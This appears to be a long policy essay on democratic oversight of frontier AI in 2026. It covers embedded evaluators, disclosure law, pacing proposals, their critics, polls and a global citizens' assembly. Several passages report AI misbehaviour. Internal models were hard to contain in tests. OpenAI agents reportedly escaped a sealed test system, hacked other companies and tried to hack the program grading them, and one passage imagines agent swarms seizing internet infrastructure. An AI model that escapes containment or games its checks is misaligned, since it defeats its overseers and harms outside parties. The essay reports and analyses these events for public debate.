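An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whom a developer gives access similar to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

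In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can be quite harmful to voters in this field, because by the time they read a finding about a model's abilities, it may be out of date or the company may already have released the model.

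METR has less power than a bank examiner, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. But the public learns more from METR, because it publishes its findings, while American bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential.

METR had published its first major result from this kind of access on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If so, voters have less time to decide what to do about AI than they would have guessed from its earlier progress. In a separate review, METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic had published in August understated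 the acceleration, which would have misled voters who relied on it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help anyone trying to copy it, and a faster race could make everyone less safe. But a company that cared nothing about safety would also want to keep these details from its competitors, so the redactions are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. METR is independent and saw the evidence, but readers can't check its conclusion themselves, so how much they learn from it depends on how much they trust METR.

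Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Since 1933, American law has required companies to tell prospective shareholders about material risks. People who might be harmed by a company's AI but don't plan to buy its shares have no comparable general right. They can read the same filing, but few voters look for warnings about AI there.

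### Models the public has not seen

Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others thought that training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

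OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither answer contradicts the main claim, and Anthropic's supports part of it. But "many" could mean 30 employees or 3,000, and readers cannot judge from a news story how serious the test failures were.

The largest gap in SB 53 concerns models that a developer uses only internally. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Otherwise, the public gets the developer's general framework, and the state gets a confidential summary of the risks. A company that decided its new model was too dangerous to release would therefore have to tell the public less about it than about a safer model that it released. The late amendment that made assessments of internal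 use confidential now looks like a serious mistake.

The gap would grow if companies permanently kept their best models to themselves. Voters currently get a rough idea of what AI can do by using it or watching others use it. They could not do this with models that were never released, so they would have to rely entirely on what companies, evaluators and leakers chose to tell them.

### Cryptography and the case for secrecy

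By early December 2026, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It also asked them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

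On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The case for secrecy is strong here. Cryptography protects bank payments, medical records and private messages, and replacing a weak system can take years because so many devices and programs use it. Publishing a working attack before then would help thieves and foreign spies far more than voters. This is a clear information hazard, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because British officials once kept quiet about the risks of beef for bad reasons.

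Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy only gains time. That time is valuable only if operators of vulnerable systems use it to replace them, which they can hardly do if nobody tells them there is a problem. The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it can benefit from an undisclosed weakness. Its request may still be right, but this is a reason not to let the NSA decide alone.

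Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate disclosing that a danger exists from publishing the method behind it. A bank needs to know that it should replace its encryption, and a voter needs to know whether the government is paying enough attention, but neither needs to know how the attack works.

A company can sometimes even prove that a danger exists without revealing the method. Some encryption is safe only because nobody can find the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a very large one. Suppose a company claimed that it could. A sceptic could choose two secret primes, multiply them and publish only the result. If the company replied with the two primes, anyone could check the answer by multiplying them, and would know that the claim was true without learning how the company did it. (This is only an illustration, and the companies' findings may concern something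 else.)

Disclosing that a danger exists can do some harm. After the bombing of Hiroshima, other governments knew that an atomic bomb would work, which removed one of the main reasons not to spend a fortune trying to build one. In the same way, announcing that AI had found a weakness in a particular code would show attackers where to look. A more general announcement, like the one in the joint statement, helps attackers much less, but it leaves the public to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat. Independent cryptographers who were allowed to see the findings could publicly confirm or dispute that claim, much as METR did for the pace of research.

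The other kinds of danger in this section are even easier to disclose without revealing a method someone could copy. Albanese could tell Australians that an AI agent had entered a government portal and leave out how it got in. Employees could tell Axios that a model was hard to contain without explaining how to help another model escape. So the secrecy objection is a good argument for redacting technical details, and sometimes for waiting until someone has fixed the problem, but it rarely justifies hiding the danger altogether. Experiments on risk communication give little support to the further worry that people will overreact to the news.

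### Amodei on why disclosure is no longer enough

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments now had to go beyond transparency laws. Anthropic had supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei thought transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take. He wrote that a detailed safety law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have made companies do pointless work while missing the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort.

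He thought the evidence had changed by 2026, above all because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks he regarded as a risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted a system like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to report incidents in these areas promptly.

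Amodei completely rejected the view, common in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", arguing that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real. He considered it his duty to be open about those risks, and called the resulting concern "democratic accountability working as it should". This is almost the opposite of the attitude that the BSE inquiry criticised. Anthropic has not always been this open. Its August risk report, published two months after Amodei's essay, understated the company's acceleration, METR found.

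Amodei's argument about speed is more worrying. He compared politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In the several years that Congress can take to pass a law, he wrote, AI could go from an "amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. He used this slowness to argue for faster legislation, though people often cite it as a reason to leave decisions to experts. He thought that neither companies nor governments could safely be trusted with such powerful AI without checks on both.

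The aviation model is also incomplete, because the essay does not say who should decide which risks are unacceptable. The public has broadly accepted the tiny risk of flying, but it has no settled view about the risks of AI.

Aviation is also far more open about its failures than SB 53 requires AI companies to be. When an airliner crashes in the United States, federal investigators publish a detailed report that names the airline and explains the cause. A separate NASA programme collects confidential reports of near misses and removes the names before publishing them, so that pilots will admit their mistakes. California treats even fatal AI incidents roughly as aviation treats near misses. An AI law modelled on aviation would require public reports to name the company whenever someone died, and keep anonymity for smaller failures that companies might otherwise hide.

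When Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the Medicare breach and the false police tip were already public. METR published its assessment two days later, Axios reported the employees' fears three weeks after the vote, and the dispute over cryptography became public in December. California's first annual report on incidents comes in 2027. Most of these voters will next choose a member of Congress in November 2028. At the pace METR measured, AI models may by then have little in common with those of 2026.

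## The 2026 dispute over who sets the pace of AI development

In October 2025, about a year before those elections, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence that would give the public a veto over the most powerful AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 in all, including five Nobel laureates.

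Under the statement, superintelligence would stay banned until scientists judged it safe and the public wanted it. At present a company may build whatever it can unless a legislature stops it, so development goes ahead if the public is divided or not paying attention. The statement would reverse this default, so a divided or inattentive public would leave the ban in place.

The statement is vague about nearly everything else. It doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how to test for buy-in. A bare majority in an American opinion poll would be a poor mandate for a decision that affects eight billion people, and nobody knows how to hold a global referendum. The global citizens' assembly that Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose might fill part of this gap. Bannon and Prince Harry could probably agree on the statement because it leaves these hard questions open.

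### From a letter to proposals for a law

In 2026 the calls for restraint spread to the AI companies themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies.

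A week later, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed too. Willison later counted 1,324 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI backed the idea as a company, saying in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

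The letter would not have slowed AI development by itself. It called for a means of slowing development but left open who would decide when to use it. The request was still useful, because if nobody can check whether a rival has slowed down, a promise to slow down mostly benefits whoever breaks it.

Some elected politicians also asked the companies to act. A document that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on its website on 4 September called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. It said this was no substitute for government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

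Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea eight days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was OpenAI's escaped agents, which had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

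His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

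Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough for researchers to learn from their misbehavior, and he thought that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He added that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This concession is limited because it does not include a say in whether companies build the technology.

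The White House preferred a looser approach. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

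### The proposals of 30 November

By the end of November, Amodei wanted a law based on five principles, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, explains what each principle would do. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessments:** a company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
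- **Testing:** the government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both their release and further training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

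The first two would close the gap in California's law that lets a company tell the public very little about a model it never releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, during which it would still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) described the shorter figure as a sign of pressure on the company from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and, according to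 Parekh, paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

The length of the wait limits how many times a year AI can improve itself. If each new model must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, compared with only four to six if the wait is 60 to 90 days. Today's developers produce far fewer than 26 generations a year, so the 14-day rule would hardly slow them now, but it would start to matter if self-improvement became extremely fast.

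In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considered Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait almost too short to discuss. He had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He understood Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after the second. He thinks the driver should stop. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the level he fears. Over six generations, the voluntary rule would add 84 days. The proposed law, with waits of 60 to 90 days, would add 12 to 18 months, which is about the extra time that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's estimate, then, the law might provide enough time, but the voluntary rule would not.

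A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, a commitment they said "every frontier lab should be willing to make".

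OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Suppose a model reads a sentence and gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so developers could agree not to go below a certain figure until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

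In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Better measures may answer these technical objections, but no measure can settle how much more capable than people AI ought to be. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That criticism is fair if the companies decide when a limit may rise, but too harsh if outsiders do.

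The proposals differ most in what they would leave to the public.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would set and check the limit | Part for voters or legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Not stated | The ban stays without strong public support |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | The US government would help to build the tools | Through the government |
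| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of unchecked progress | Developers, with government support, and embedded evaluators | More time for public debate |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, release, and the use of new models to build the next | The law, with official or licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Congress passes the law, and states can add to it |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | How far AI exceeds people | Developers would agree on shared limits | A commitment for developers to make |

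### Whether company heads should write the rules

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, replied to Amodei's September essay within a week. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any of them once they hindered the company.

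Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, because no law or threat of heavy fines backs them. He also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, or $80,000, would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the industry paid them well instead, they would depend on it for their income. Karpf compares that arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

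Events since then have partly addressed Karpf's criticism. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's own risk report, which a captured auditor would not do. But one honest report in the first two months is little evidence of how evaluators will behave after five years of job offers. Amodei's November outline also gives the government the power to block training, which goes well beyond the self-regulation Karpf attacked.

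Karpf proposes instead that governments use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could enforce existing rules and hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively. Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calling Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation but warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

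David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, also distrusts companies that ask for regulation, but draws the opposite conclusion. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but here it means that a company is asking for rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself.

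The charge of capture has some merit. If every developer has to wait 60 days, a company that is two months ahead stays two months ahead, and a firm that already employs hundreds of safety researchers will find the paperwork easier than a newcomer does. But the outline exempts companies that are not near the frontier, so it would not burden most start-ups. The leading company also loses the most from waiting, because it has the best model to use for building the next one. A rule that is in Anthropic's interest can still be a good rule, but the charge is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write it.

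Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, without a system of official approval. She points out that the European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. Sacks's critics tend to overlook that liability has a democratic merit, because injured people in the United States can often take a company before a jury of ordinary citizens, drawn by lot, who hear evidence and make a binding decision.

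Liability works badly for the largest harms, however. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $2 billion. Liability therefore gives it only about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. There may also be no court left to hear a claim after a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei or the Statement's signatories fear.

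### Whether to slow down at all

In September, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's call within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and officials in Washington called the alarm a hoax. Nvidia would presumably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, which gives Huang a financial interest in the dispute but does not make him wrong.

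Amodei himself supplies two of the better arguments against slowing down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay in medical research can do. He also writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If six waits of 60 to 90 days delayed American companies by 12 to 18 months, they would use up the whole lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since a company could keep working with its older models during each wait, but anyone who thinks democracies must stay ahead still has good reason to worry. Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls on chips while trying to reach an agreement with China. His plan depends on the Chinese government cooperating on safety with a country that is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

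Sacks told CBS News in September that it was up to developers to make their technology safe, and added, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). "Panic" seems the wrong word, even if the proposals turn out to be unnecessary. The people he was answering were chiefly AI executives and researchers who had seen the systems at work, and the main proposals were for audits and waiting periods.

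The government's refusal to regulate has a claim to democratic legitimacy too, because Americans elected Trump in 2024 and voters can punish a president's decision against a safety law. But leaving safety to the developers also means that unelected people decide how much danger everyone else will face. Landymore (2026) mocks this result in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writing of Altman's worries, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

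### Handing decisions to AI

All these proposals assume that people will keep making the important decisions. In late November, the companies began to argue publicly about whether people should. On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

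Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Altman then publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

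Rule by superintelligent AI would be pure technocracy, with authority based entirely on superior knowledge. One of Dahl's objections to human guardians is that nobody has both the moral and the technical knowledge that ruling requires. Defenders of AI rule could reply that a sufficiently capable AI would have both. His other objections are harder to answer for an AI than for human guardians. Somebody would have to train the AI and check its values, and at present that would be the staff of a few companies. People could not easily remove it if it ruled badly. Altman and Brockman argue in their post that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

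Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but many decisions fall between the two. An AI that drives a car makes life-critical decisions every second, and few people would call that a surrender of free will. An AI that decides which patients get the available hospital beds is also doing a task, but its choices reflect a judgment about whose life comes first. A legislature could reasonably let it do this job if the legislature had set the priorities, doctors could overrule it, and the hospital could still run without it. The last condition is the easiest to lose, and the right to switch the system off is of little use once nobody remembers how to allocate the beds.

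### What the public wants

The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence released a poll with it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, cites the poll as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public support. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or should never be built, and only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development.

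The Future of Life Institute wanted a ban, so polls from organisations that did not are a useful check on its findings. Gallup ran one for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI policy, ran another. Anthropic's large YouGov poll also asked about slowing down.

| Poll | Sample and date | What people chose | Share |
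|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September and October 2025 | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be built | 64% |
| Gallup | More than 3,000 US adults, April and May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | More worried that government will not go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 58% |
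| Anthropic and YouGov | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November and December 2025 | Slowing AI development for safety is among their top three measures | 27% |

A campaigner could accurately quote Gallup's 80% and an opponent Anthropic's 27%, because the two polls measured different things. Gallup's respondents chose between rules and speed, and only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Anthropic's respondents had three picks from a list of safety measures that included slowing down. Someone who would gladly accept slower AI but cares more about privacy, jobs and children would count towards the 80% but not the 27%.

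The phrase "proven safe" also makes the Future of Life Institute's option easy to accept. Nobody can prove that superhuman AI is safe, just as the biologists of 1976 could not give Cambridge's mayor the 100% guarantee he wanted. Some of the 64% may have wanted an effectively permanent ban, while others may have meant that companies should test their products properly. The wording also omitted the downsides of waiting. If a pollster asked half the sample whether American companies should wait, and the other half whether they should wait even if Chinese companies did not, the second group would surely be less supportive.

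Public support for rules is more solid than support for any particular pace. Polls by organisations with different interests have found it, and Gallup's respondents chose rules even though the question included a drawback. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and 56% worried more about too little regulation than too much, almost the same share as in the general public, so leaving this question to experts would not have changed the answer much. No poll has shown how long the public wants to wait or what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

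People inside AI companies and people outside them differ more over what AI will be able to do than over what it can do now. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compared August surveys of its own staff and of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

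The agreement about the present counts somewhat against the incompetence objection, since the public seems to have a fair idea of the technology it is judging. The staff have an advantage in forecasting, because they use models nobody else has seen. But people who expect very little from AI are unlikely to apply to an AI company. If the staff are right, the gap between their expectations and the public's is a problem for public control, because a voter who thinks such AI is decades away has little reason to care whether a company waits 14 days or 90. Companies could narrow the gap by publishing more of the evidence behind their staff's expectations, including the results Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

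### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. AI was a more prominent issue than in any earlier American election. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Voters can already see these harms, but they do not see the pace of AI self-improvement in their daily lives.

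*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is unsurprising, because a voter has many opinions but only one vote for Congress. Someone who strongly wants AI to slow down, but cares even more about abortion or the price of food, will vote on those issues. The election result therefore gives Congress a right to legislate on AI but very little guidance on what to do.

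AI companies and their investors had tried to influence the result. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman later signed the call for limits on superintelligence. His positions are compatible, since someone can oppose a patchwork of state laws and still want developers to agree on limits, but they also fit the suspicion that he prefers limits developers set for themselves. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

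Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. This is mildly reassuring about capture, because it suggests that a large budget could not simply buy a Congress opposed to regulation. But Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, so a group's success depended heavily on how many Democrats it had backed, which makes it hard to tell what the money achieved. Industry money also funded both sides, since Anthropic backed the pro-safety groups. Voters who wanted to slow AI down were therefore partly relying on one AI company to outspend the backers of another.

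Transformer wrote that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. His administration had chosen a voluntary accord in September. In the week after Amodei published his outline for a law, Trump's adviser called the proposal regulatory capture.

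## The proposal for a global citizens' assembly on AI

Any American law on the pace of AI would affect billions of people who cannot vote in American elections. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants to give them a say through a citizens' assembly with members from around the world. She first proposed one in 2023. In August 2026 she set out a way to consult the public within months, using the AI companies' chatbots. In September she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued that an assembly everyone trusted could help rivals slow down together.

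The original proposal was a reply to a hearing in Congress, where Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus had asked for a government agency to regulate AI and neither had mentioned the public. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, suggested that a global assembly agree on the boundaries of AI and on a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then work out policies for their own countries. The UN would commission the process, as the most likely source of legitimacy at the global level, but other groups, including leaders in AI, would design and run it.

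The proposal had some precedents. An online climate assembly with members from around the world met alongside the UN climate conference of 2021. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens with a multilingual website that drew 5 million visitors. These show that organisers can recruit willing strangers in many countries and translate between them. But neither tried to stop powerful companies from doing something they badly wanted to do.

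### A consultation run through chatbots

Landemore's August plan was a response to a statement by economists. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists four organisers, one on leave at Anthropic and another a researcher at METR. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

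The signers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objected that society appeared in the statement only as a beneficiary. This criticism is a little harsh, since the statement is only four sentences long and voters choose many of the policymakers. But she is right that the signers did not ask anyone to find out what people want from AI.

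Ideally, Landemore would hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible and then a global one. She doubts that there is time, so she proposes to start with something faster and replace it later:

- Chatbot consultation: AI companies would ask their users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stay visible.
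- Online deliberation: people around the world would discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- Assemblies: countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, convened by the UN, would then ratify, amend or replace the text.

The chatbots are fast and reach many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report similar numbers for theirs. Online deliberation would also let people argue with each other and check each other's arguments, which a summary of separate answers does not. Meta's forum on bullying in virtual worlds, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, suggests that such deliberation is feasible on a moderate scale. The assemblies would add selection by a proper lottery and the backing of public authorities.

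The final text would have about as much legal force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their reputation. Landemore also expects that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to chips on favourable terms.

The comparison with human rights is a poor fit for her timetable. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two treaties that made most of it legally binding didn't come into force until 1976. She wants to use chatbots because AI may become radically more powerful within a decade.

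### Who would answer, and who would write it up

Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people, over a quarter of the world's population, are still offline. The American chatbots she has in mind are also unavailable in mainland China, one of the two countries that matter most for the pace of AI. She invites Chinese technology leaders to join, but their chatbots operate under government censorship, so the answers would be hard to trust on a question like who should govern AI.

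A huge number of replies doesn't fix this. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, collected more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had drawn many of its names from lists of telephone and car owners, who were richer than most voters, and many of the people it wrote to did not reply.

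Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those documents instead of voiding them. That is true, but American women waited more than 130 years after the drafting of the Constitution for a national right to vote. Her better reply is that the assemblies would correct the draft, but this only works if there is time to hold them.

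The companies' control of the tools is a more serious problem, because a company could influence both the questions and the summary. Landemore's questions let someone answer that they want nothing from AI, but none is directly about whether companies should slow down. Moderators might also screen out any demand to stop training larger models, as those in Anthropic's 2023 consultation probably would have.

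Even an honest company could produce a slanted summary. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the values of 25 leading AI models with those of survey respondents in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of the societies surveyed, and the models tended to narrow the range of moral views. A devout farmer in Nigeria might explain at length to a chatbot why AI should never give religious advice, and the summary might reduce this to "respect for diverse beliefs".

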